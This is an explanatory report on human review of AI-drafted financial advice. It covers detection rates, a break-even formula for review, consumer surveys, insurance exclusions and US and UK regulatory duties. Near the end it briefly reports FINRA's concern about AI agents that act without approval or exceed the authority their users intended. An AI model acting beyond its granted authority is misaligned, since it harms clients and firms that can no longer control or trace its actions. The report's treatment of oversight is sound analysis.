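Linking each statement in a draft to its source addresses a different cause by giving the adviser something to check against and making checking quick. This would have helped with Deloitte's footnotes. Links don't reveal a fact that the draft omits, because there is no statement to link. To help the adviser catch omissions, the software could list the facts in the meeting transcript that the plan did not use, where the $60,000 would stand out.

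More explanation doesn't always help people catch errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, the FCA tested explanations of AI credit decisions on consumers. Some of the decisions rested on wrong data and others on flawed logic. People who saw a list of the data the AI had used were worse at spotting wrong data but better at challenging flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Advisers may respond differently, but a firm should probably test whether its source links help them catch planted errors before it relies on those links.

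An adviser can also form her own view before she opens the draft, so that the AI's answer doesn't become her starting point. The savings bank's bankers did this and still did no better than the AI alone, so the method may not help a reviewer who has no extra information. Doing it for a whole plan would also use up most of the time the AI saves. As a compromise, she can first write down three or four things, such as the retirement date, any large payment due soon and a sensible range for shares. If the technician's adviser had noted "$60,000, two years, keep safe", a draft that put the money in shares would have been hard to approve by accident.

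The AI can correct some of its own errors. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of cause and effect, they restored the missing warnings in 71 to 100% of cases. The request takes one sentence, and software could send it before the adviser sees the draft. But it also specifies what kind of fault to look for, so it would probably work less well on faults nobody has anticipated.

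Flagging an error helps only if the reviewer then fixes it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, in which an AI flags suspicious cases and a person corrects them. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors when reviewers fixed every real error the AI flagged, but only 17 did when reviewers fixed 60% of them. The failed attempts still took up review time.

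### What happens to advisers who only review

An adviser who drafts a plan must decide which facts matter, find the rule that applies and choose the assumptions, whereas one who reviews a plan mostly has to recognise these things. He et al. cite research in software suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check its work, and that experienced people are the ones who mostly have those skills.

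Researchers have measured in medicine, but not yet in finance, whether using AI weakens people's ability to spot problems without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, but the doctors were experienced and the change took only months.

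The danger for an advice firm is that the model gets worse and the firm needs its reviewers again, as in the last row of the earlier table. Advisers who have only become less attentive may recover once they start seeing errors. Those who have forgotten how to build a plan will take longer, and a junior adviser who has only ever approved drafts may never have learned how. However, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* cites work in which people who collaborated closely with an AI learned from it and reflected more on their own reasoning.

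Regular practice is a precaution that takes fairly little time. A firm could have each adviser write one plan in 20 from scratch and only then compare it with the AI's version, which would mean three plans a year for an adviser who produces 60. The firm would also get a competent plan for the same client by someone who had not seen the AI's answer, which ordinary review seldom provides.

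## What margin of error is acceptable

If an hour of an adviser's time costs her firm $120, a five-minute check of an AI draft costs $10. The check is worth the money if an error in the draft could lose a client her pension, but probably not if the worst possible error is a misdated meeting. For drafts in between, a firm can estimate how rare errors must be before checking costs more than it saves.

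### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the error rate (*e* in the earlier formulas), *d* the detection rate, *L* the average loss from an error that reaches the client, and *r* the cost of reviewing one draft. A review prevents a loss only when the draft is wrong and the adviser catches the error, which happens in a share *p* × *d* of drafts. The average saving per draft is therefore *p* × *d* × *L*, and review pays for itself when

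*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the error rate at which review only just pays:

break-even error rate = *r* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a review costs $10 and catches 60% of errors. If an uncaught error costs $2,000 on average, the break-even error rate is 10 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.8%. If an uncaught error costs $50,000, the break-even rate falls to about 0.03%, or one draft in 3,000. The costs and the catch rate are assumptions, and a firm would have to use its own.

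Firms need to update the detection rate regularly, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If that rate fell from 60% to 40%, the break-even rate for $2,000 errors would rise from 0.8% to 1.25%. A firm that still used the detection rate from an older, less accurate model would overestimate how much money its reviews were saving.

Reviewers also spoil some good drafts. If the adviser spoils a share *w* of them, and each costs the client as much as an AI error would, the rule becomes

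break-even error rate = (*r* + *wL*) / (*dL* + *wL*)

If the adviser spoils one good draft in 1,000, the break-even rate rises only from 0.8% to 1.0% when errors cost $2,000, but it rises sixfold, from 0.03% to 0.2%, when they cost $50,000. So in high-stakes work, the adviser's own mistakes can matter more than the cost of her time.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on quality control, proposed a similar rule for factories. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the break-even defect rate is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. A company should inspect every part if its defect rate is above that level, and none if it is below. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each, although only 15 in 100,000 were defective and a repair cost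 $30. With 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting $17.76 per television. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

Under this rule, a firm checks every draft if checking saves more than it costs, and none otherwise, because checking half the drafts brings half the saving at half the cost. This holds only if every draft is equally likely to be wrong and every error would cost the same. A firm that can tell which drafts are riskier can do better by checking selectively.

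Deming also assumed the factory would test each finished product before shipping it, so a bad part cost the company a repair. An advice firm usually has no later test, and the client bears the loss until somebody notices the error. Even in manufacturing, the cost of accepting a bad part is hard to estimate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) accepts the logic of the formula but warns that most of this cost is damage to the company's reputation.

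### One error rate and four kinds of work

Suppose an AI gets 1% of its drafts wrong, whatever the task, and a $10 review catches 60% of the errors. The table applies the rule to four outputs, again with assumed losses.

| Output | Average loss per uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Average saving from a $10 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting note | $500 | 3.3% | $3 |
| Client email | $1,000 | 1.7% | $6 |
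| Tax calculation | $2,000 | 0.8% | $12 |
| Pension transfer | $50,000 | 0.03% | $300 |

A firm can't decide what to review if it knows only that its AI is "99% accurate". On these figures, it would lose money by checking notes and emails, gain slightly by checking tax calculations, and take a serious risk by letting a pension transfer through unchecked. A British client who transfers out of an old employer's scheme may give up a guaranteed income for life and generally can't get it back. Checking such a transfer properly would take more than five minutes, but even an hour's review, at $120, would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.4%.

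Error rates in tax work are still far above the break-even rate. The best model in DAPLab's TaxLab test got the final outcome wrong on about 18% of returns. At that rate, a $10 check that caught 60% of $2,000 errors would save about $218 per return.

The result for meeting notes may be misleading, because the $500 is an average. It could mean that 49 of every 50 errors cost about $200 each and the other costs $15,000. That larger loss could occur if the note omitted the technician's $60,000, the money went into shares and the shares fell by a quarter. Reading the whole note would still not be worth $10. But suppose the adviser spent one minute, costing $2, checking only that the note recorded any large payment due soon, and caught 90% of such omissions. That check would save $2.70 on average. A firm can therefore stop reading a document in full and still check the one or two facts that could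 do the most damage.

### Losses that an average conceals

A low error rate can still affect many people. A firm that sends 500,000 AI-written messages a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong sends 500 wrong messages. If each error costs a client $1,000, under the rule the firm should not review the messages, because reading them all would cost $5 million and catch 300 errors, or more than $16,000 per error caught. Compensating all 500 clients would cost only $500,000. But the firm can pay only the clients it can identify, and if nobody reads the messages, it has to wait for clients to complain.

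The rule also counts one loss of $200,000 as equal to 100 losses of $2,000. That may be reasonable for a firm with thousands of clients, but the technician would lose half her savings. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts about the same however much one has. On that assumption, her $200,000 loss is as bad as 138 people in her position losing $2,000 each.

Errors that happen together are also worse for the firm. Suppose it writes 10,000 plans a year, 0.1% of them are wrong, and each error costs $20,000. If the errors are unrelated, the firm can expect about ten a year and set aside $200,000. A supplier's update that spoiled 200 plans once every 20 years would produce the same average, but it would cost the firm $4 million in a single year. Mills warns that a fault in a widely used model could affect many firms at once without any of them seeing a change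 large enough to prompt action.

Recommendations that are individually defensible can still cause harm collectively. *AI's uncomfortable question for advisors* (Randall, 2026) reports that Tobias Pross, chief executive of Allianz Global Investors, fears that investors who rely on the same LLMs will make similar trades and suffer together when the market turns. An adviser who reviews one plan at a time would not notice this problem.

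Review is worth more than the rule suggests when many plans share a fault, because an adviser who catches one of the 200 bad plans can alert the firm to the rest. If advisers read only a random 5% of all plans and caught 40% of the errors in them, they would still have a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 200. Deming's "no inspection" also allowed for sampling. SPC for Excel stresses that a company must still inspect enough parts to know that its supplier's process is stable.

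Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that claims on professional indemnity insurance, which covers firms for negligence, often arrive long after the mistake. A firm that estimated *L* from its first year of complaints would therefore set it too low. If a fault went unnoticed for six years, the firm in the example could have written 60,000 plans in that time.

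*L* also depends on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose a firm waits a week before carrying out each transfer, the client or the receiving provider notices half of the errors in that time, and cancelling costs $100. The average loss from an error would fall from $50,000 to about $25,000, and the break-even error rate would double. The delay would help clients as much as halving the AI's error rate, and would probably be easier to arrange.

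### What to compare the error rate with

The break-even rule bases the number of errors a firm should tolerate on the cost of preventing them. Sellers of AI often prefer to compare its errors with people's. Shew's *AI copilot vs autonomous agent*, a buyer's guide from Gradient Labs, which sells AI agents to banks and lenders, advises firms to "Benchmark against your team, not perfection." This is fair up to a point, since a standard of zero errors would rule out human advisers too. But to apply it, a firm has to know how often its advisers' own plans contain material errors, and few firms are likely to have counted.

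An AI and human advisers may also cause different amounts of harm at the same error rate. A hundred advisers who each get 1% of plans wrong will probably make a variety of mistakes, while an AI may make the same mistake for every client with an inherited account. A firm that already uses a co-pilot should compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer, rather than with unaided advisers.

For people without an adviser, it is fairer to compare unchecked AI advice with no advice at all. Mills reports that 61% of UK adults with at least £10,000 to invest keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. Suppose an unchecked service made 99 of 100 such savers better off by $800 each and cost the other one $10,000. The average gain would be $692 per saver. Most people would call that a good service, but the client who lost $10,000 would not. The firm would have to be honest about the risk and have a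 way to find and compensate that client.

A firm could instead set a ceiling for each level of harm. It might accept errors in 1% of outputs when they cost less than $500, but in only one output in 10,000 when they would cost a client a tenth of her savings or could not be undone. The rules Mills describes already require UK financial firms to do something similar for breakdowns, by deciding how long each important service could be out of action before the harm became intolerable. A ceiling prevents a firm from justifying one client's ruin by pointing to minutes saved on thousands of others. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and verifying a ceiling of one in 10,000 takes a lot of evidence.

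A looser standard would let a firm make as many mistakes as it can find and compensate clients for. That could work well for a miscalculated fee, which the firm can refund with interest. It works badly if the technician has to keep working until 66, because money doesn't give her back the two years. It could also encourage firms to treat harm to clients as an ordinary expense. Mills raises a similar worry that a firm racing to adopt AI might come to see regulatory penalties as a "priced risk."

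An advice firm would do best to set limits on severe errors and use the break-even rule for other errors. Comparing a service with no advice is more useful for deciding whether the service should exist.

### The arguments for dropping review and for keeping it

The first argument for dropping human review is cost. A client who invests $30,000 at a 1% annual fee pays $300 a year, which covers two and a half hours of an adviser's time at $120 an hour. Meetings alone could use that up, which helps to explain why advisers prefer richer clients. Debasish Patnaik, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Bloomberg that AI is rapidly improving guidance for the mass affluent (people who are comfortable but not rich) and could reduce the need for human intervention in their routine planning and investment decisions. Randall reports that Patnaik expects advisers to concentrate on clients with more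 than $1 million to invest.

Shew adds that human review can't keep up with demand. If a bank's messages double overnight, its AI can answer them all, but its reviewers can't read twice as fast. An AI agent also runs the same checks at any hour. Gradient Labs' agents put each reply through more than 20 automatic checks, including for signs that a customer is vulnerable. Shew argues that tired reviewers start approving whatever they see. In her example, a reviewer who approves a reply without reading it fails to stop it from revealing a fraud investigation to the person under investigation, which can be a crime in the UK.

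Her evidence of accuracy is weaker. Gradient Labs says its agents resolve around 60% of cases on the first day and 80 to 90% once established, and that customers rate them higher than human teams. Neither figure is an error rate, and a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Shew also recommends a co-pilot for low-volume, highly bespoke work and says work requiring a lot of judgement is harder to hand over in full. Both descriptions fit a retirement plan much better than a query about a missing payment.

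On the other side, Randall reports that the fund company T. Rowe Price argues AI should do the preparation and analysis, while advisers supply the judgement, empathy and context that clients expect in important decisions. T. Rowe Price sells funds through advisers, so it has its own reasons to value them. But its point about context is good, because even a much better model can't use a fact that nobody has recorded.

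Keeping a reviewer also means somebody can answer for the recommendation. Mills accepts that a reviewer can add judgement and accountability, but thinks it isn't enough for a firm to say that a person is "in the loop." The firm has to decide what the reviewer should look for, what information she gets, when she can intervene and how it will record her objections.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of work. Shew's arguments are convincing for large numbers of small, similar tasks where mistakes are soon noticed. T. Rowe Price's arguments apply to a few large decisions that depend on facts about one person. A client email could belong to either category, depending on whether it confirms an appointment or answers a question about leaving a pension scheme.

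### What clients say they would accept

In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Yonder showed each of them three versions of an AI service. The first only made recommendations, the second acted but asked permission each time, and the third acted alone within limits the customer had set.

| What the AI does | Would use it | Would use it for saving and investing | Would not use it |
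|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | 36% | 34% | 52% |
| Acts with permission each time | 30% | 28% | 56% |
| Acts alone within set limits | 20% | 20% | 68% |

The respondents also expected more mistakes when nobody had to approve each action. For the version that only recommends, the share who thought it would reduce the chance of a mistake was 20 percentage points higher than the share who thought it would increase it. The gap fell to 6 points for the version that asks permission. For the version that acts alone, the share expecting a higher chance of a mistake was 13 points larger. The descriptions gave no error rates, so people seem to have assumed that their own approval would prevent some mistakes.

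That makes the survey an imperfect guide for advice firms. In these examples the customer gave permission and no adviser was involved, so the answers don't show how much people would pay for a professional's check. They also don't show what error rate people would tolerate. Clients may still want a person, since 42% named a preference for speaking to a human as one of the main barriers to using AI for their money.

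Better accuracy would persuade only some doubters. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong and 30% chose a proven record of accuracy. Another 24% said nothing would. Two-thirds were very concerned about being left unprotected, and 62% were very concerned about mistakes that cost them money.

The people most willing to do without approval may understand the risks least. Among regular AI users who trust AI to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid misleading them, Yonder found that 51% would use AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of more sceptical regular users. The trusting users were also about twice as likely to believe that they could complain if a general-purpose tool gave them bad advice. A firm that offered unchecked advice to whoever agreed to it would therefore attract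 many clients who had misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

Clients do some checking of their own. Between 62% and 80% of people who had used AI to shop for a product, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* reports that in a separate FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, 86% understood that they should check the sources AI tools cite. But people who check a chatbot's answer may not check a plan from their adviser, because they are paying the adviser to have checked it.

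### Who pays when the AI is wrong

One member of Mills's focus groups asked, "If it does something and it cost me loads of money, am I protected?" When the advice comes from a regulated firm, the firm is normally responsible, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The insurance broker WTW tells professional firms in *AI isn’t just a tech issue* (2026) that "AI-driven insights are still your advice".

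The firm can try to recover the money from its AI supplier, but software contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes. A limit of $100,000, for example, would cover 2.5% of the $4 million loss from the faulty update. Few businesses seem to see suppliers as their main risk. Actuarial Post's *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk* reports that when the insurance firm Everywhen asked businesses and professionals to name the biggest professional indemnity risk, 41% chose AI mistakes and 1% chose vendor failures. If a firm uses an outside supplier's model, the same event could be both an AI mistake and a vendor failure.

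The firm's insurer comes next. Americans usually call professional indemnity insurance "errors and omissions" (E&O) cover. The FCA's *Professional indemnity insurance* explains that the regulator requires certain firms to hold it so they can pay justified claims without becoming insolvent. The insurance also reduces claims on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can compensate clients of failed firms with money from firms still trading. In the United States, the fund that protects customers of failed brokers doesn't cover losses from bad advice.

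Until recently most insurance policies did not mention AI, so a firm could hope that its ordinary cover applied. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* describes insurers adding AI exclusions ahead of 2026 renewals. Because each type of policy is narrowing separately, a firm can hold several and still have no cover for its loss. Jeziorski (2026) reports in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that by August 2026 sweeping exclusions were spreading rapidly through renewals of cyber, E&O and general liability policies. Zywave's *How AI is creating new commercial insurance coverage gaps* finds the most aggressive exclusions in professional liability and E&O, which an advice firm would rely on after a bad recommendation.

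The broadest exclusions are "absolute" ones, which remove cover for any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI. The insurer Berkley has applied them to products including errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary liability insurance, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. Read literally, such an exclusion would apply to a co-pilot as well as to an autonomous system. If an adviser carefully reviewed an AI-drafted plan but missed one error, the insurer could refuse to pay because AI was involved.

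Other insurers are less strict. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that some cyber insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover AI-related incidents. However, a cyber policy is unlikely to pay for an unsuitable pension transfer. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* stresses that cover varies widely between policies. The broker Howden's *Professional indemnity in 2026* reports that the supply and price of indemnity insurance for UK advisers have stabilised after some difficult years. Advice firms can still get insurance, but they need to check the policy's terms on AI.

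NAPA Benefits (2026), which sells insurance to US investment advisers, warns that liability often grows when automation reduces independent review of recommendations and client communications. An insurer that shares this view could charge a firm more, or refuse to cover it, if it drops human review. The firm should therefore ask its insurer how the change would affect its cover before making it, and get the answer in writing.

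An adviser who is insured today may not be covered for a claim made in six years. In an earlier survey by PIMFA, a trade body for UK wealth managers and advisers, 56% of 84 firms had significant restrictions in their indemnity policies. Godfrey, in *More than 80% of advice firms not confident*, reports that some of these restrictions left firms without cover for past advice on transfers out of guaranteed pensions. Insurers could restrict cover for past AI-drafted advice in the same way if claims began to rise. In an older dispute, lawyers for the compensation scheme pursued 530 financial firms to recover what the scheme had paid to investors after the investment firm Keydata failed. Miller, in *Keydata*, describes one adviser whose insurer refused to cover the claim, citing exclusions in the policy.

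If the faulty update cost 200 clients $20,000 each and the uninsured firm had only $1 million to pay them, each would get $5,000. In the UK, the compensation scheme might make up some of the rest, and other firms would pay for it through their levies. Elsewhere the clients would probably bear most of the loss.

These arrangements also affect whether a firm keeps review at all. The firm pays for every review, but it pays for an error only when a client notices and claims. If clients claimed for one error in five, a $2,000 error would cost the firm $400 on average, and its break-even error rate would be 4.2% instead of 0.8%. At any error rate between those two, the firm would save money by dropping review, even though review was worth more to its clients than it cost.

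An insurer's quote could narrow that gap. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to review 10,000 plans, and its insurer would charge $150,000 more a year to cover them unreviewed. The firm would save $50,000 a year by keeping the review. But the insurer would price only the claims it expected to pay, and clients would still bear the cost of errors nobody noticed.

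## What the law requires regardless of accuracy

For most advice work in the United States and the United Kingdom, the law allows a firm to send clients plans that no person has reviewed. The main rules hold the firm responsible for its advice and require it to supervise how it produces that advice, but they seldom require a person to read each piece before the client receives it. None of them sets an error rate below which those duties end.

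| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Must a person review each output first? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | US investment advisers | No |
| Regulation Best Interest | US brokers' recommendations to retail customers | No |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | US brokers' written messages to more than 25 retail investors | Yes, with exceptions |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokers' trades and correspondence | No, the firm may review by risk |
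| Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | UK financial firms | No |
| FCA rules on leaving a guaranteed pension | UK pension transfer advice | Yes, a specialist must give or check the advice |
| EU suitability rules | EU investment firms | No |
| Australian guidance on digital advice | Australian licensed firms | No, but people must review the advice regularly |

### One bad plan, two legal questions

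Suppose an AI-drafted plan puts the technician's $60,000 into shares, the market falls by a quarter, and she complains. Her complaint is about one recommendation, so the firm has to show that it had a reasonable basis for making that recommendation to her. Proof that its AI wrote 9,999 other plans correctly would not help. The firm would struggle because she mentioned the house in a recorded meeting.

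A regulator might also ask whether the firm supervised its advice properly. The 9,999 good plans are useful evidence on that question, as are the tests the firm ran before launch, the samples it checked and how quickly it corrected the fault. A firm with a very accurate AI could therefore owe the technician compensation without having broken any supervision rule, while one that tested nothing could break the rules even if, by luck, no client lost money.

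Even if the adviser had read the plan before signing it and missed the $60,000, the firm would still be responsible for the recommendation.

### What American firms owe each client

In its 2019 interpretation of investment advisers' fiduciary duty, the SEC said the duty of care includes reasonably inquiring into the client's finances and goals, and reasonably believing that the advice is in the client's best interest. An adviser who knows the client can form that belief by reading her plan, and staff at a robo-adviser can form it by testing the questionnaire and the rules that turn answers into portfolios. In its cases against Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment, the SEC objected to what the firms had told clients and to weak procedures, but not to the lack of a person approving each portfolio.

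It is harder to say how much testing would justify the same belief about plans written by an LLM, because the cases a firm tests may not include a client who has promised a child money for a house. The firm would have a better argument if it also automatically checked each plan against the facts in the transcript, because it could then cite a check it had done for that particular client.

A separate SEC rule requires investment advisers to adopt written compliance policies, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The firm decides how much of its output to sample.

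Regulation Best Interest, which has applied to brokers since June 2020, works similarly. A broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. It must also disclose the main facts about the relationship, deal with conflicts of interest, and maintain policies designed to meet these requirements. If a broker's AI recommended that the technician move her 401(k) into an IRA, the broker would need reasons that applied to her fees and taxes, even if the AI had a low error rate across all the broker's customers.

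Under either standard, a firm may drop the adviser's check, but doing so without a substitute would be risky because the firm has to explain afterwards why it thought the plan was right for that particular client.

### Which messages a supervisor must approve first

Brokers also have to follow FINRA's rules, which come closest to requiring a human check on every output. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* classifies a written message as correspondence if it reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days, and as a retail communication if it reaches more. A suitably qualified principal (a supervisor registered with FINRA, normally after passing an exam) must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it.

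Suppose an adviser at a brokerage has an AI write a paragraph recommending a bond fund. She sends it to 20 clients on 1 March and to another 20 on 20 March. Forty people have received it within 30 days, so a principal should have approved it first. If she had sent the second batch on 5 April instead, the paragraph would have remained correspondence.

Two exceptions matter for AI. A principal doesn't have to approve a retail communication in advance if it makes no financial or investment recommendation and doesn't promote the firm's products or services, or if it is posted in an online interactive forum. The firm must still supervise both kinds of communication as it does correspondence.

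| AI-written message | Class | Must a principal approve it before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up email to the technician alone | Correspondence | No |
| Identical email recommending a fund to 60 clients in one week | Retail communication | Yes |
| Newsletter to all clients promoting the firm's portfolios | Retail communication | Yes |
| Newsletter to all clients explaining a tax change, with no recommendation or promotion | Retail communication, excepted | No |
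| Chatbot's reply to one client's own question | Usually correspondence | No |
| Stock chatbot answer recommending a fund to anyone who asks, seen by more than 25 clients in a month | Retail communication | Yes |
| Reply in the firm's public discussion forum | Retail communication, excepted | No |

These classes follow from the wording of the rule, but an LLM can easily produce messages that are harder to classify. For example, it could write a different email to each of 60 clients, all recommending the same bond fund. Under a literal reading, each email is correspondence because it reaches one person, yet 60 people have received the same recommendation. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the recommendation and the instructions to the LLM before any email goes out, then review a sample of the emails afterwards. This takes less time than approving 60 emails, and the principal still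 checks the part most likely to harm many clients at once.

Schwab's AI-written portfolio summaries raise a similar question, since each client sees a different one, but the answer may not matter much in practice. If the summaries are correspondence, no principal has to approve them in advance. If they are retail communications, the first exception should cover them as long as they make no recommendation and promote nothing. A firm therefore has a good legal reason to limit an unreviewed AI feature to providing information. Calling a recommendation "information" would not qualify it for the exception, which depends on what the message contains.

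The content standards are the same for every class. A broker may not make a false or misleading statement, or leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. The rule also forbids describing returns as free of income tax when the tax is only postponed. If an AI-written email told the technician that her traditional 401(k) grows "tax-free", the firm would break the rule, because she will owe tax when she withdraws the money. Software could search every outgoing email for that phrase and would catch it more reliably than a tired reviewer.

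### How brokers may review the rest

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* covers correspondence and trades and leaves final responsibility for supervision with the firm. Firms must have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, and such a system can still let some errors through. FINRA already used this standard when the current rule took effect in December 2014.

The rule calls for a registered principal to review all transactions in the firm's securities business, but a note to the rule permits a risk-based system. Under such a system, the firm concentrates on the areas with the most violations and the most serious ones, and doesn't examine each trade in detail. A broker whose AI rebalanced 10,000 accounts in a morning could therefore comply without anybody reading every order.

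A firm's procedures for correspondence must identify certain subjects, including complaints, customers' instructions and anything to do with customers' funds or securities. Beyond those, the firm decides how much to review. If it doesn't review all correspondence before use, it must train staff in its procedures, document the training and check that they comply. It must also capture, acknowledge and respond to every written complaint. An AI that answers client emails by itself therefore needs a reliable way to identify complaints and pass them on. If it missed the complaint in "I thought you said this money was safe", even an accurate reply could leave the firm in breach.

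Brokers have long used software to choose which emails a supervisor reads. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) reports that FINRA accepts screening based on a lexicon, or list of suspicious words, but holds each supervisor responsible for any deficiency in the criteria that would make the system unreasonable. A supervisor can read a lexicon and see that it lacks the word "safe". An LLM would probably catch many more of the complaints that contain no obvious keyword, but its full criteria aren't written down for a supervisor to inspect. The supervisor responsible for an LLM screen would have to test it on real complaints and keep the results.

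When a principal reviews a message, the firm must record who reviewed it, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA adds, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A log that shows only a name and a click would be poor evidence of review. A principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. The firm must also be able to identify from its records who prepared each outgoing message, so a broker using AI would be wise to record which employee or approved system sent it.

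A broker can't normally treat an adviser's check of her own AI draft as the firm's supervisory review. FINRA bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, with allowances for very small firms and the most senior executives. The firm therefore usually needs someone else to supervise the adviser, however carefully she checks her drafts, and even if she stops checking them. For an ordinary email to one client, FINRA's rules don't require the adviser's check, though it is the most familiar safeguard in the co-pilot model. The check helps the firm show that it took care over the advice, but the firm could try to show that in other ways.

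FINRA's 2026 oversight report raises additional concerns about AI agents, including agents that act without human validation and approval, agents that exceed the authority their user intended, and chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do, how to restrict their actions, and where to keep a person in the loop, which it leaves to the firm to decide.

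In October 2026 FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in New York that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI." According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, Randich wants accountable people to look at the results, the models and the processes that firms are moving to AI, and thinks this will matter even more as agents spread. He also advised firms to keep humans in the loop where appropriate. His remarks aren't binding, but they fit the text of the rules. A firm can satisfy the rules by having people examine how the AI works and how its results turn out, except where Rule 2210 requires approval in advance.

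### Britain's duty to clients and its named managers

Under the UK's Consumer Duty, a firm must not cause its customers foreseeable harm, must tell them what they need to know, and must help them work towards their financial goals. Ben Player, a partner at the law firm TLT, explains in *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) that the Duty applies to automated decisions just as it applies to human ones. The article is about insurance, but the Duty also covers investment advice to retail clients.

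The word "foreseeable" gives a firm's own error figures some legal weight. If a firm knows that its AI omits a major fact from 1% of plans, it can foresee that some clients will suffer, and it has to respond. It might do so with a better model or an automatic check rather than by having a person read every plan. The FCA also expects firms to monitor outcomes once an AI service is live, so a firm can't avoid the problem by refusing to measure its errors.

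Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are responsible for parts of a firm's business. The FCA can fine or ban a manager if the firm breaks the rules in that person's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. British law therefore already makes a person, as well as the firm, answerable for the systems used in that area. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for these managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their area from the design stage. They don't need to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge those who are.

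Mills concludes that the overall framework "remains sound". He received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing how the regime assigns accountability. Firms wanted clearer guidance on how to comply with the regime as they automate more. Their agreement is only modest evidence that the rules protect clients, because firms usually have good reasons to prefer rules they already know. But it suggests that firms don't see the existing law as a ban on automation.

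Mills finds more strain as AI becomes more autonomous. Accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. Suppose a senior manager approves an AI planning tool in January, after her staff have tested it on 500 old cases. The supplier updates the model in June, and by July clients are receiving plans from a version the firm hasn't tested. She could hardly rely on the January tests to show that she had taken reasonable steps. She would need the supplier to tell her about changes, and her staff would need to rerun the 500 cases before the new version reached clients. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends firms consider strengthening their contractual rights to notice of changes.

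Mills thinks full autonomy is "unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework" or with what the British public wants. One of his priority recommendations is for the FCA to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its frameworks as it goes. He does not propose an immediate ban or a new rulebook.

UK law makes an important exception for advice on leaving a guaranteed pension. FCA rules require a pension transfer specialist, an adviser with an additional qualification, to give or check the advice to each client. A firm could let an AI draft the analysis, but it couldn't drop the specialist by showing that the AI was more accurate. Errors in this kind of work cost the most and are the hardest to undo, so the law and the break-even rule lead to the same conclusion here.

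### What the FCA means by human oversight

The FCA published a paper on good practice in the use of AI on 19 October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. The paper contains 20 short case studies and covers both tools that support staff decisions and systems that act alone, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA presents the examples as illustrations that create no new requirements. Firms may organise themselves differently but should expect supervisors to ask about the same points.

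Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, and that relying too heavily on manual review can give a firm false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. The FCA also criticises oversight that has become a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq explains that a firm relying on people to stop bad outcomes should consider whether to change the model or how the model is deployed.

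In terms of the earlier formula, the FCA would have the firm lower the error rate instead of relying on a high detection rate. Suppose advisers keep having to add house purchases that the AI left out of its meeting summaries. The FCA's reasoning favours changing the summary tool over sending a memo that asks advisers to read more carefully. The firm would make the tool list every large payment the client mentioned, and then test whether the omissions stop.

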